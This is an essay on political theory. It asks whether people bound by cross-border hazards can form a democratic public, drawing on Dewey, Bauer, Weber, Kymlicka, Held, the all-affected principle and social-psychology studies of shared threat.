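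In 1944 Dewey wrote that people used to believe, wrongly, that breaking down physical barriers would by itself unite them morally. After the Second World War he returned to the world scale in a new introduction to *The Public and Its Problems*, written in 1946 and quoted by Narayan. There he observed that people increasingly saw the dealings between states as having "properties that constitute a public", and so as needing some political organisation. His evidence was the founding of the United Nations and the debate over what kind of body it should be. People were now arguing about which dealings between states were public and which were private, as they had long argued about matters within a country.

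This cautious claim concerns relations between nations. The public he describes seems to consist of states, which had begun to accept political responsibility towards one another. A fisherman in the Cook Islands would belong to it only through whichever government represented him. The founding of the United Nations shows that governments had recognised a common problem, but it is weaker evidence that the people they governed had recognised one another.

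In an essay of the same year, *World Anarchy or World Order?*, Dewey went further and addressed the world's peoples as well as their officials. He asked whether a world government was possible, whether one nation would impose it or many would build it together, and what powers it should have. He thought only cynics and defeatists would deny that people could create one. Narayan quotes his main argument, that scornful people would once have said the rule of law was impossible across a territory as large as the United States.

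The comparison shows that size alone does not prevent government. But Dewey's 1927 book describes the same United States as a country with nationwide laws and a public that could not identify itself. If the American case is the model, a world government could form and still leave the world's people as bewildered as American voters were in the 1920s. Dewey acknowledged the "immense difficulty" of the task in the essay.

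### Narayan's global democrat and Cochran's bottom-up route

Narayan reads these texts as the work of a fully fledged global democrat. He traces this commitment to 1918, when Dewey wanted a federation of nations with its own legislature, courts and administrative commissions. Dewey hoped the federation would ease tension between states and so encourage voluntary groups to form all over the world. He lost faith in the peace settlement that followed, but Narayan argues that he never gave up the aim. On this reading, democracy has to advance both between states and among publics that reach across them, and its failure within a country slows this progress, because American voters who cannot trace what affects them are poorly placed to join anyone else in controlling it.

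Narayan admits that Dewey never set out a systematic plan, and plausibly explains that a blueprint would have gone against Dewey's belief that publics must remake institutions as circumstances change. The global theory is therefore partly Narayan's own construction, assembled from lectures, articles and prefaces that Dewey wrote over almost thirty years. It is clear enough from these texts that Dewey wanted democratic government on a world scale, but he wrote much less in them about how people in different countries would come to form the public behind it.

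Molly Cochran, a scholar of international relations, offers one way to fill that gap. Narayan takes from her a rough division between top-down routes to global democracy, which extend parliaments, courts and citizenship beyond the state, and bottom-up routes. Cochran uses Dewey's pragmatism to argue for the bottom-up route, in which people affected by a particular problem form publics across borders and press existing bodies to answer to them, without waiting for a world parliament.

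In his 1927 book, Dewey thinks it somewhat futile to discuss political machinery before a public exists to use it. He wants non-political forces to organise themselves and then transform political structures. In his 1946 writings, however, he welcomes an organisation that governments had set up from above. He may have been willing to start wherever he saw an opportunity.

### Publics that form when institutions fail

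Noortje Marres argues that people become involved in politics through particular issues, especially those that existing institutions cannot settle. She finds this idea in both Lippmann and Dewey, though their quarrel tends to hide it. Lippmann's account supports her, since in it the parties to a problem try to settle it first, officials step in if that fails, and public opinion comes into play only when the officials fail too. So although complexity bewilders people, as Dewey said, a problem too complex for the usual authorities also gives outsiders a reason to get involved.

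This makes a public across borders easier to imagine. Its members would need only an issue that no government was dealing with, not a common language, a shared history or neighbourly feeling. Such issues are common where harm crosses borders, because each government can say that someone else is responsible for dealing with it.

But publics of this kind may not last. Lippmann expected people to lose interest as soon as some workable arrangement ended the crisis, whether or not it was just. Dewey similarly feared that opinion which appears only in emergencies can be right about the emergency and still do nothing about its causes, like a doctor who brings down a fever but leaves the disease. Being involved in an issue also doesn't give people power over whoever is causing it, and the institutional failure that may bring them together leaves them with no institution that has to listen to them.

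A public's short life matters less if it leaves rules or institutions behind. The people who wanted to stop blood feuds did not have to stay alarmed, because judges carried on the work using rules of compensation. Within a city, residents angry about tram fares can get the council to pass a rule that outlasts their anger. Residents of six countries angry about the same hazard face six governments. Unless one of those governments or a joint body takes on the work, it stops when the residents lose interest.

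## What turns people with the same fate into a community

People in six countries who are angry about the same hazard will find it easier to keep pressing their governments if they think of themselves as one group, but the hazard alone may not make them one. Writers who assume it will often speak of a "community of fate", in German *Schicksalsgemeinschaft*, a phrase David Held used in the 1990s for people whose fortunes are linked across borders. Earlier writers had used the phrase in arguments about nations, and the first theorist to define it carefully denied that having the same fate is enough to form such a community.

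### Bauer's distinction

In *The Question of Nationalities and Social Democracy* (1907), the Austrian Social Democrat Otto Bauer (1881–1938) wanted to explain nations without appealing to race or to an eternal national spirit. He lived in an empire where no nation had a majority. Germans made up only 36 per cent of the population in its western half (Máiz and Pereira 2020, *Otto Bauer*), and in many border areas people of different nationalities lived side by side. Bauer defined a nation as all the people whom a community of fate binds into a community of character. By character he meant the attitudes and values people acquire from a common history. These can change over time, and they compete in each person with other loyalties such as class and religion.

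Otto Bauer's definition of a nation depends on the difference between a similar fate and a community of fate. People have a similar fate when the same thing happens to each of them separately, but a community of fate requires that they undergo it together, in constant contact, so that each influences how the others experience it. Bauer's example is industrial workers in England and Germany, who live under much the same capitalist conditions but have little to do with one another. An English worker and an English factory owner have opposed interests, yet they live in the same town, read the same newspapers and argue over the same elections. *Otto Bauer (1881–1938)* (Czerwińska-Schupp, 2017) quotes him as writing that "only the shared experience and suffering of a fate" produces a nation.

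The Dutch Marxist Anton Pannekoek disagreed with many of Bauer's conclusions but defended this distinction. In *Class Struggle and Nation* (1912), he observed that the peasants of China, India and Egypt lived in similar economic conditions without a trace of community between them. The classes of England did form a community, even though much of their influence on one another came through struggle, so a community of fate in this sense does not require harmony.

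Contact also tends to reinforce itself. Bauer held that people create a common language with those they deal with most, and then deal most with those who share their language. This helps explain why a division between two populations can outlast its original cause. By Bauer's standard, the families in Apia and Suva who lived under the same French fallout in 1966 had a similar fate, but they would have needed regular dealings with each other to have a common one.

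Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of German Social Democracy, objected that Bauer's definition did not distinguish nations from other groups. A class, a town, a guild or a political party can also have a common historical fate, and Kautsky thought language was what made a nation. Bauer replied that Kautsky had confused a common fate with an equal one. Czerwińska-Schupp explains that Bauer also regarded language as secondary, because it is a means of communication and some separate nations share a language.

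This reply works against the example of a class scattered over several countries, but not against the guild. Its members met, traded and quarrelled for generations, so they had a common fate in Bauer's sense. Pannekoek accepts the point and treats the nation as one kind of community of fate among several. He thinks the medieval Church was another, since it gave the peoples of Europe a common history and stock of ideas. This weakens Bauer's theory as a definition of the nation but makes it more useful for thinking about hazards that cross borders, because a community of fate need not be national. The Church also shows how limited such a community can be, since its common language was Latin and only educated people could influence one another across the continent.

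Today a Samoan and a Peruvian can talk to each other for almost nothing, and Bauer's theory gives some reason to expect communities to grow out of such contact, though less reason to expect them soon. He thought national consciousness formed slowly because people resist whatever seems new or foreign. His standard also leaves out the wish to make decisions together, which matters for self-government. Two groups can influence each other constantly without having that wish, as the Austrian Empire's quarrelling nationalities often showed.

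### Memory, and who gets left out

Max Weber (1864–1920), a German sociologist, put more weight on what people remember. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death, he argues that a tribe with no political organisation may survive through the memory of its members once acting together, typically in a single conquest or defence. The belief that they descend from common ancestors comes after the joint action, and the ancestry may be imaginary.

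Weber's best example is Alsace, a region that had passed back and forth between France and Germany. Most of its German-speaking inhabitants still felt partly French, despite sharing a language with Germans. Weber found the reason in the museum at Colmar, where the custodian showed him French flags, firemen's and soldiers' helmets and relics of the Revolution. These objects, which an outsider might think trivial, reminded the Alsatians of how France had freed them from feudal lords, a story that served the same purpose for them as heroic legends had for older peoples.

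This adds the passage of time to Bauer's account. People who go through an event together may disperse afterwards, but if they keep telling the story, their children can belong to the group without having been there. A worldwide hazard can provide such memories only if people in different places tell a recognisably similar story about it. People in France and Samoa, for example, are unlikely to have told the same story about September 1966.

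Weber also describes memories and loyalties that followed political organisation. Surveyors drew the borders of some American states as straight lines, yet the inhabitants developed a strong sense of belonging to them. He had heard of families travelling from New York to Richmond so that a child would be born a Virginian. A community can therefore form within an arbitrary border over some generations. If this is right, the absence of fellow feeling across borders today does not prove that common institutions couldn't produce it.

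The same process can define a group by whom it expels. Weber mentions Germanic kin groups that sided with Rome and lost their place in the tribe's territory, although the tribe had no government to sentence them. After the First World War, German nationalists used the idea of common fate much more harshly. They presented the trenches as the place where Germans of every class had become one people, and Nazi writers described the nation as a community of blood and fate. The Nazi Party had already declared in its 1920 programme that only people of German blood could belong to the national community and that Jews could not.

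About 100,000 German Jews had served in the First World War, and some 12,000 had died. They had shared the nation's fate in the same trenches as their neighbours. Under Bauer's theory they belonged to the nation, because he based membership on living and acting together. The Nazis based membership on descent instead, but kept the language of fate. Máiz and Pereira stress that Bauer's idea of the nation, as open and full of argument, was far from the nationalism that followed. Bauer, who came from a Jewish family, died in exile in Paris in 1938.

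The facts of who suffered what do not determine who counts as "we", because somebody has to tell the story and can leave people out. People can also be left out of a story about humanity, though less obviously. A government that tells its citizens they all share the same fate may be asking them to stop complaining about who is in charge.

### Kymlicka's criterion

Will Kymlicka (1999) takes a stricter view of community in *Citizenship in an Era of Globalization*, a commentary on Held. He accepts that some of the most important forces shaping people's lives cross borders, but argues that how people respond to those forces, rather than the forces themselves, determines the limits of a community of fate. What matters most is "what sorts of collectivities they identify with when responding to those forces".

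Kymlicka's test case is the North American Free Trade Agreement, which from 1994 exposed Canadians, Americans and Mexicans to increasingly similar economic pressures. People in each country kept asking what sort of society they wanted and what they owed their fellow citizens. Kymlicka found no sign that Canadians had come to feel much responsibility for Mexicans, or thought they ought to respond as Mexicans did. He cites a survey of social policy in rich countries by the political scientist Keith Banting, which found that governments under similar global pressure were still responding in distinctive ways. The survey is good evidence that national politics had survived, but the claim about feelings is Kymlicka's own observation, and he cites no opinion research for it.

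Kymlicka's criterion lumps together caring about other people's fate, feeling responsible for it, wanting to share it and wanting to deliberate with them about what to do. People can have some of these attitudes without the others. A Canadian may give generously to earthquake victims in Mexico without wanting Mexicans to vote on Canadian taxes, and wartime allies can plan together while caring little for each other. For a self-governing public, the most important attitude is probably the willingness to deliberate and accept joint decisions, which sympathy makes easier but cannot replace.

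Kymlicka doubted that this willingness existed beyond the nation. He was a member of Greenpeace and supported its efforts to mobilise people worldwide against acid rain and illegal whaling, but he did not think that trying to influence Brazil's forest policy made him and the Brazilians citizens of one democracy. He pointed out that Danes wanted to discuss European affairs among themselves, in Danish, and to hold their own government to account for what it did in Brussels. He was more hopeful than Held about citizenship within states, but less so about citizenship beyond them.

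If Kymlicka is right, people could deal with a common danger through their separate governments and never form a single community. This works poorly for people whose government has no influence over the source of the harm. A Fijian in 1966 could do little more than ask the colonial government to complain to France. Kymlicka may also mistake an effect for a cause. The free trade agreement gave North Americans no parliament and few occasions to decide anything jointly, so one would not expect them to have learned to see themselves as a group that makes decisions together. Weber's example of the Virginians suggests that this could change, but does not show that it would.

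### Common threat at a summer camp

All three theorists make claims about psychology that researchers can partly test. The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues made the most famous attempt in 1954 at Robbers Cave, a state park in Oklahoma, and reported it in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (1961). They housed 22 boys in two separate groups. The boys were about eleven, all white, Protestant, middle-class and strangers to one another. For about a week, neither group knew about the other. The boys named their groups the Rattlers and the Eagles.

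The researchers then set the groups against each other in a tournament with prizes. The boys traded insults, burned a flag and raided cabins. Bringing them together for meals and films did not help, and they threw food at the meals. In the last stage, the staff created problems that neither group could solve alone. They cut off the camp's water supply, for example, and the boys had to search for the fault together. When a truck that was to fetch food failed to start, both groups pulled it with their tug-of-war rope.

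After several such tasks, the share of Rattlers' friendship choices that went to Eagles rose from 6.4 to 36.4 per cent, and the share of Eagles' choices that went to Rattlers rose from 7.5 to 23.2 per cent. Most choices still fell within the boys' own groups. The result supports Bauer in one respect, since being in the same place under the same conditions did not bring the groups closer until the boys had to act together.

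Sherif had tried a different remedy at an earlier camp in 1949, uniting boys from rival groups against an outside team. That also reduced hostility, but he thought it was a poor general solution because uniting people against a new enemy produces a larger conflict.

Later critics have given good reasons for caution about Sherif's findings. It seems that an existing community can resist pressures that divide strangers. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the psychologist and writer Gina Perry reconstructed a camp that Sherif ran in New York State in 1953 and abandoned. The boys there had made friends before the staff divided them, and when the staff secretly provoked quarrels, the boys largely stayed on good terms and came to suspect the adults. Perry argues that the Oklahoma staff also did more to stir up hostility than the published account suggests. In 1983 Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer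 reported that competition among about thirty sea scouts who already knew one another did not produce the expected hostility.

In 1976 the psychologist Michael Billig raised another objection, that the experimenters were a third group in the camp and held all the power. They had caused the water shortage and could end it at any time. The boys cooperated to repair the supply but gained no control over the people who had cut it off. Of the five conditions for a self-governing public, the boys achieved some mutual recognition and organisation but no authority.

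### Strangers in an emergency

Better evidence on danger comes from people who survived real emergencies. John Drury, a British social psychologist, has argued against the old belief that crowds panic. For *Everyone for Themselves?* (2009), Drury, Chris Cocking and Stephen Reicher interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies. Many had felt united with the strangers around them, and those who felt this most strongly reported more helping. Survivors often traced the feeling to realising that everyone was in the same danger.

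The same researchers examined accounts from more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses of the London bombings of 7 July 2005. The passengers, mostly strangers on their way to work, were in dark, smoke-filled underground trains and did not know whether more explosions would follow. Survivors and witnesses often described people helping one another and rarely described selfishness.

These studies make it plausible that a common fate can create a group within minutes, even among people with no shared history. This seems to conflict with Bauer's view that communities take generations to form, but the passengers did have the contact he required, and in an intense form, because they could see and hear each other. The evidence is limited because people described the events afterwards. Those who received help may remember more unity than there was, and those who behaved badly had less reason to come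 forward.

In a larger study, Drury and colleagues surveyed 1,240 adults affected by the magnitude 8.8 earthquake that struck Chile in February 2010. They reported in 2016 that people more exposed to the disaster had a stronger sense of common fate. People with a stronger sense of common fate tended to identify more with other survivors, and those who identified more gave each other more emotional support. Because the survey took place after the earthquake, it cannot show that exposure caused the identification, but its results fit the order that the interviews suggest.

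Such groups often fade. Evangelos Ntontis, Drury and colleagues interviewed residents of York, in northern England, more than a year after floods in December 2015. For many, the closeness had weakened once the water had gone and neighbours no longer faced the same problems. Where it lasted, people had kept it going, for instance by meeting socially and marking the anniversary. Weber's point about memory applies here too, and even among neighbours it took deliberate work to stay close.

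### From a train carriage to eight billion people

Size alone does not rule out a worldwide community. Nearly all Canadians are strangers to one another, yet Kymlicka is confident that they care about each other's fate. But passengers on a stalled train all face the danger at once and can see who is helping, whereas most people learn about their fellow sufferers in a worldwide danger from the news, usually national news in their own language. Helping may also mean years of higher taxes and a long argument over who should pay them, which is a more demanding test than passing someone a bottle of water.

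Some people identify with humanity as a whole, and this affects what they do. Sam McFarland and colleagues designed a questionnaire in 2012 that asks how close people feel to their local community, their fellow citizens and people all over the world. Respondents typically feel least close to people all over the world, but they differ a good deal. In an experiment published in 2011, Nancy Buchan and colleagues had more than a thousand people in six countries, including Iran, Russia and the United States, divide tokens between themselves, a local group and a "world" group of only twelve people. Those who identified more with the world gave more to the world group, even after accounting for how much they expected others to give.

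It is much less certain whether a threat increases such identification. Almost everyone on earth faced the coronavirus within a few months, which made the pandemic seem an ideal test. In 2020, Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and colleagues surveyed some 2,500 people from more than 80 countries and found that those who identified more with all humanity were more willing to follow health advice and help others. But the study does not show that the pandemic increased this identification, since participants may have identified with humanity just as strongly before it.

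Evidence on national attachment is stronger. Chris Sibley and colleagues compared 1,003 New Zealanders who answered a survey during the first weeks of the 2020 lockdown with 1,003 closely matched people who had answered before the lockdown. The lockdown group was more patriotic and trusted politicians and the police more. In a 2022 study of 49,968 people in 67 countries, Jay Van Bavel and colleagues found that people who identified more strongly with their nation reported more distancing and hygiene and more support for health measures. A worldwide danger may have strengthened national groups, and national loyalty may have helped people deal with the danger. This is close to what Kymlicka would have predicted, since the governments giving the instructions were national.

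How people picture a threat may also matter. Immo Fritsche and colleagues reported in 2012 that reminding people in Germany and Britain of what climate change could do to their own country made them more authoritarian and more hostile to groups they saw as a threat. In experiments that Tom Pyszczynski and colleagues published the same year, people who had just thought about their own death became more supportive of peace after imagining climate change as a worldwide catastrophe, but not after imagining a local disaster. The results are compatible, but the experiments measured attitudes shortly after a prompt. In ordinary life, few people are prompted to think about the whole planet without also being prompted to think about their country.

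In *The Source Model of Group Threat* (2019), Katharine Greenaway and Tegan Cruwys argue that a threat from outside a group tends to unite its members, while a threat from within tends to divide them, because members start to ask who is to blame. An asteroid would threaten humanity from outside, but people caused the fallout of 1966. Opponents of the French tests needed to recognise one another across oceans and to distinguish themselves from the government carrying out the tests. An appeal to common humanity would have helped with the first task but could have hindered the second, because humanity also included the people who ordered the explosions.

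## Held's overlapping communities of fate and the claims of all who are affected

In *Democracy and Globalization*, David Held (1997) describes a world of "overlapping communities of fate", meaning that the fortunes of different countries are more tightly entwined than ever before. He does not require members of such a community to undergo a fate together, as Bauer did, or to care about one another's fate, as Kymlicka did. People can belong to one without meeting, liking or even knowing about each other.

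The communities overlap because each issue connects a different set of people. A family in Copenhagen shares the Baltic Sea with Poles and Estonians, depends on the same financial markets as savers in New York, and shares the climate with everyone. No single border contains all these groups. The members of a group also have unequal power over what happens to it. Held contrasts people who are at home in the world's capitals and leading hotels with villagers in sub-Saharan Africa, whose lives may depend heavily on global forces they cannot control.

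### From entwined fortunes to common institutions

Held had published the full theory two years earlier in *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995). Taken together, the book and the 1997 lecture give an argument in five steps:

1. The fortunes of countries are closely entwined.
2. Decisions made in one country therefore shape lives in others.
3. A decision is democratically legitimate only if the relevant community consents to it, normally through elections.
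4. For many decisions, the relevant community is no longer just the nation, because it includes people abroad whom the decision significantly affects.
5. Some decisions therefore need democratic institutions that reach across borders.

Held supports the claims about interdependence with figures, most of them economic. Foreign exchange trading had passed a trillion dollars a day, and in about fourteen years its ratio to real trade had grown from 11 to 1 to more than 55 to 1. A government that wanted to spend its way out of a recession now had to consider how currency traders would react. His starkest examples involve pollution, including acid rain and the Chernobyl accident. This is good evidence that decisions in one place affect people in another, although Held grants that the effects differ greatly between countries such as the United States and Peru.

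It is harder to show that people abroad belong to the relevant community. Held argues for this largely by asking questions, such as who the proper constituency is for policy on mad cow disease, nuclear energy or the harvesting of rainforests. He is right that a national election does not settle these questions. But if a Brazilian forestry law affects Norwegians, it does not follow that they have a right to vote on it. To draw that conclusion, Held needs something like the all-affected principle.

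Even someone who accepts that principle might leave the matter to elected governments and their diplomats. Held answers that the most powerful states would then settle matters to suit themselves. In their 2011 article *Cosmopolitan Democracy*, Archibugi and Held report that critics such as the philosopher Allen Buchanan and his colleagues would settle for accountable international organisations, law-abiding governments and more democratic countries, with no directly elected world parliament. Held's worry about power is a strong reason to want common rules and courts, but a weaker reason to want a parliament, which powerful states could also ignore.

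Held would move a decision with foreign effects above the state only if it meets three conditions: the people significantly affected form a group that crosses borders, lower levels of government cannot deal with the matter satisfactorily, and only a transnational setting can make the decision democratically legitimate. The third condition does little to sort cases, because critics dispute whether legitimacy requires a transnational setting. In his 1995 book, Held gives a more usable version based on how many peoples a matter affects, how severely it affects them, and whether a lower level of government could handle it as well. For example, two towns on either side of a border can deal with a noisy factory themselves, but protecting the ozone layer requires a higher level of government.

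Lupel (2005), in *Tasks of a Global Civil Society*, summarises the institutions Held proposed. Held would start by reforming the United Nations and work towards a global parliament, a connected system of courts and an international military force, which would reduce reliance on the United States. A "Boundary Court" would decide whether a disputed matter belonged to local, national, regional or global bodies. Held also wanted stronger regional parliaments and cross-border referendums.

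National governments would remain, and the 1997 lecture describes the new bodies as a complement that could override them only in defined areas. This is consistent with the book's prediction that the sovereign state would "wither away", because Held expected the state to lose its claim to final authority over everything within its territory.

### The all-affected principle and a power station on the border

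Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the principle to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law, that what touches all similarly must be approved by all. The maxim belonged to private law, but Edward I of England used it in 1295 to summon bishops and abbots to Parliament. The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the idea its modern democratic form in 1970, but he worried about where it led. A friend in Latin America had suggested to him, half seriously, that people there should take part in United States elections because the results mattered so much to them.

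A "say" can be a vote, a chance to speak at a hearing, or only a promise that officials will consider one's interests. Held needs something close to a vote, because he ties legitimacy to consent at the ballot box. Much then depends on what "affected" means, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a country is closing the nuclear power station that supplies 10 million of its people and must choose a site for a new one. If it builds beside the border, the wind will carry any radioactive release abroad. An accident would harm nobody at home but would cost each of 2 million neighbours €100,000 in lost health and property. The chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000 each year, or about 0.4 per cent over the station's forty-year life. At a remote inland site, an accident would harm nobody, but electricity would cost each customer €50 a year more. The customers' bills will change whichever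 site the country picks. Of the customers, 5.5 million prefer the border site and 4.5 million the inland one, while all the neighbours want the inland site. Everyone who has a vote uses it.

One version of the principle gives a vote to everyone the decision actually affects, and counts living under the risk as an effect. If only the customers vote, the border site wins, which puts the neighbours at risk and means that they should have voted. But if the neighbours vote too, the inland site wins by 6.5 million to 5.5 million. The station then never endangers them, so the decision has not affected them and they should not have voted. Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, concluded that this version is incoherent, because whom a decision affects depends on what people decide, which depends on who votes.

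Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome would affect. The neighbours can then vote, since one of the two sites would endanger them, and the inland site wins. This works if the options are already fixed. But someone might propose burning coal, which would warm the climate for everybody, or damming a river that flows into a third country. If everyone whom some proposal might affect has a claim to help set the agenda, the electorate grows to include nearly the whole world. Goodin accepted this, and wrote that the democratic ideal would mean giving "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

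In an electorate of 8 billion, the neighbours would have one vote in 4,000, and people with no interest in either site would make the decision. Eerik Lagerspetz, in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, argues that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one, but that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose, finding the right boundaries for democratic decisions. Goodin did not think a world electorate was practicable either, and suggested that international law might instead compensate the people affected. Compensation would not give the neighbours any say, however. The customers could afford to pay for the expected harm of €20 million a year, because the border site would save them €500 million a year, but they could not afford an actual accident, which would cost €200 billion, ten times their savings over forty years.

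One could try to stop the expansion by counting only people whom the decision will probably affect. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, distinguish this version of the principle from those that count people who are actually or possibly affected. It requires someone to choose a threshold. A threshold of a 1 per cent chance of harm over the station's life would exclude the neighbours and one of 0.1 per cent would include them, so whoever chose the figure would in effect choose the site.

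Angell and Huseby think the weight of a person's vote on a decision should depend only on how much that decision affects her interests. This fits the intuition that a family who might lose its home should count for more than a customer with a slightly higher bill. But the weights depend on how one measures a stake. Weighting by expected loss gives the neighbours very little power, because a neighbour's expected loss is €10 a year and a customer's is €50. If the weights follow each person's worst possible loss, the neighbours outvote everyone else, since a neighbour could lose €100,000 and a customer €2,000 over forty years.

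| Who votes | Neighbours' share of the vote | Site chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Customers only | 0% | Border |
| Everyone actually affected | No stable answer | No stable answer |
| Everyone whom either site could affect | 16.7% | Inland |
| Nearly everyone in the world | 0.025% | Depends on outsiders |
| Customers and neighbours, weighted by expected loss | 3.8% | Border |
| Customers and neighbours, weighted by worst loss | 90.9% | Inland |

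Goodin (2024) later points out, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, that people would exaggerate their stakes if officials asked about them. He prefers a higher tier of government with limited powers, in which everyone has one vote for representatives who handle many matters. A neighbour with a lot to lose over the power station might have little to lose over the next few questions, so stakes would roughly even out. This is a sensible way to avoid measuring stakes, but it would do less for people who live downwind or downstream and have more at stake nearly every time.

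### Is being affected the right test?

Many decisions affect people who have no claim to help make them. The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the example of a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband may change all their lives, but none of them gets a vote on it. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects more generally that advocates of global democracy do not specify what is wrong with being affected.

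One response is to count only the most serious effects. Mark Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice and the All Affected Principle*, limits the principle to people's essential interests in developing themselves and determining their own lives. This would exclude someone who merely dislikes the view of a cooling tower but include someone who might have to abandon a home. It does not fully deal with the suitors, for whom marriage may matter as much as anything else in life. To handle such cases, a defender of the principle also needs to put some private matters beyond the authority of any electorate, as Goodin does.

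The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, under which the people whom a law binds should have a say in making it. Its supporters draw on the old idea that a government must justify its power to the people it coerces. The neighbours would get no vote, because the law that licenses the station does not order them to do anything. In Goodin's 2007 example, a fishing quota binds only the country's own fleet but affects everyone who fishes the same waters. Because the principle gives no say to the others who fish there, it also seems poorly suited to harms that cross borders, such as fallout.

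The all-subjected principle also doesn't reliably keep the electorate national. As Goodin notes in his later chapter, states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism, so their laws bind a great many people who had no part in making them. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties in even the best version of the principle and suggest treating it as a subset of the all-affected principle.

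In *Democratic inclusion*, Bauböck (2018) sees no need to choose a single ground for inclusion. He thinks that people affected by a decision can claim consideration of their interests, people under a government's coercive power can claim equal protection from its laws, and people with a lasting stake in a political community can claim citizenship. The Espoo Convention of 1991 already gives affected neighbours much the same consideration. Governments that have joined it must notify one another when they plan a nuclear power station that could do serious harm across a border. They must also let the public on the other side comment, but the home government still makes the decision.

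This seems the most defensible use of the all-affected principle. The principle helps identify people whom decision-makers have wrongly ignored, but it is a poor way to decide who should vote. Held could object that a government has not obtained anyone's consent if it can disregard what they say. But giving them more than a hearing would require people on both sides of the border to accept joint decisions that went against them.

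### Whether there is a community to do the deciding

Alexander Wendt, a scholar of international relations, doubts that globalisation will produce such people. In *A comment on Held's cosmopolitanism* (1999), Wendt agrees with Held that globalisation is eroding national conceptions of community, but observes that this is different from creating transnational ones. For example, a worker may lose faith in a parliament that cannot control the movement of capital without feeling any closer to workers abroad. Wendt thinks that a democracy of states is much more likely than a democracy of individuals, and might even be acceptable.

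Held never claimed that a world community already existed. According to Lupel, Held says in the 1995 book that there is no "common global pool of memories" on which to build one, and in the lecture he does not guarantee that the new transnational movements will succeed. So Wendt's objection does not refute the claims of affected people, but it does make "community" a misleading word for them. Wendt's alternative also has a drawback. If each country had one vote on the power station, the two governments would deadlock, although 6.5 million of the 12 million people concerned want the inland site. The 4.5 million customers who side with the neighbours would have no way to make their votes count.

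Lupel objects that setting up Held's order would tend to require coercion, because many people would not freely choose it and neither states nor companies have an immediate interest in handing over power. Archibugi and Held hope that many separate reforms will add up and encourage others, and they don't expect a single grand plan. They admit that most proposals from the previous two decades had so far come to nothing.

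Calhoun, in *Cosmopolitan Liberalism and its Limits*, thinks that Held and similar writers pay too little attention to solidarity. Democracies have usually depended on strong connections and mutual recognition among members of a particular people, which help keep them loyal even when a decision is contentious. Calhoun doubts that "thin identities" can do the same. He describes the European Union, which supporters of global democracy often hold up as a model, as less democratic than any of its member states. He says Europeans can build solidarity only by integrating more with one another and less with outsiders. He also suspects that world citizenship appeals most to those with the money to travel. For everyone else, he says, lacking a reasonably strong state to rely on is a disaster.

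Much of this is compatible with Held's theory, since Held also wants to keep states and add transnational bodies alongside them. The two views differ over what would happen when a transnational body overrode a state and somebody had to pay. The British political theorist David Miller has emphasised the role of trust in such cases. People who govern themselves by discussion have to moderate their demands, and they do so more readily if they expect others to do the same. The customers might accept higher bills for the sake of their neighbours' safety if they trusted those neighbours to make a similar sacrifice one day, perhaps over a dam upstream. Without that trust, each side has reason to hold out for as much as it can get.

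In a 2009 paper that List and Koenig-Archibugi discuss, Miller lists interpersonal trust among the qualities that a group needs to function as a demos, along with sympathy, agreement on ethical principles and stable relationships. The need for these qualities is a serious objection to creating a world parliament now, but a less serious objection to ever creating one, because people can learn to trust one another through repeated dealings. Two countries that have managed a river together for decades, for example, have had time to find out whether the other keeps its word.

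Held's defenders can raise a similar doubt about Kymlicka's demand for fellow feeling, since such feeling shows who wants to decide together, not who has a claim to do so. Goodin calls it morally arbitrary whom people feel attached to. In his view, a common history or territory matters because it entwines people's interests, and interests can become entwined in other ways. The customers' indifference would not make an accident less harmful to the neighbours.

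Held's plan would also leave room for the national debates that Kymlicka values. This defence separates the claim from fellow feeling, but it gives no reason to expect the customers to comply if they were outvoted.

### Building a people that can act

Valentini examined four accounts of the demos and concluded that none of them was enough to rule out global democracy. List and Koenig-Archibugi think the effects of global problems make all of humanity a reasonable candidate for a demos, but that to qualify, humanity would still have to be able to act together democratically, as a state can.

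List and Koenig-Archibugi define an agent as anything that has beliefs and preferences and acts on them. A cat is an agent, and so is a well-run state. A rock is not, and neither are people who happen to share an underground carriage, unless they begin to organise. A population can pass the test before it has common institutions, provided it could realistically acquire them. List and Koenig-Archibugi judged in 2009 that the people of the European Union had moved closer to passing, whereas the people of Yugoslavia had failed as their country broke up.

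To act as one, a group needs preferences that do not contradict each other, and majority voting may not provide them. List and Koenig-Archibugi imagine that the world divides into three equal camps over greenhouse gases:

- **Many Europeans** would most like all countries to cut emissions, then only rich countries, then none.
- **Some of the world's poor** would most like only rich countries to cut, then none, then all.
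- **Sceptics about global warming** would most like no countries to cut, then all, then only the rich.

Whichever option the world chose, a majority would prefer another. Two of the three camps prefer cuts by all countries to cuts by rich countries alone, two prefer cuts by rich countries alone to no cuts, and two prefer no cuts to cuts by all countries.

If one camp grew to more than half the world's population, it would win every vote and the contradiction would disappear, but people would be just as divided. List and Koenig-Archibugi therefore also require cohesion. People may need to agree on some fundamental matters, such as basic rights, but otherwise it may be enough to agree on what the dispute is about, even if they want different policies.

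If everyone saw the dispute as one about how many countries should cut, the options would run along a scale from all, through the rich, to none, and people would like an option less the further it was from their favourite. The sceptics break this pattern because they rank the middle option last. If they ranked it second, it would beat both of the others. The economist Duncan Black proved that when everyone's preferences fit a single scale in this way, majority preferences never form a cycle, and the option favoured by the person in the middle defeats or ties with every other. List and Koenig-Archibugi use the largest share of a group whose preferences fit one scale as a rough measure of cohesion. That share is two-thirds in the original example, and it would be the whole group if the sceptics ranked the middle option second.

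If every possible ranking were equally common, such circles would become more likely as groups grew and options multiplied. But real opinions cluster, and researchers have found surprisingly few circles in practice, although List and Koenig-Archibugi knew of no study that had looked across borders.

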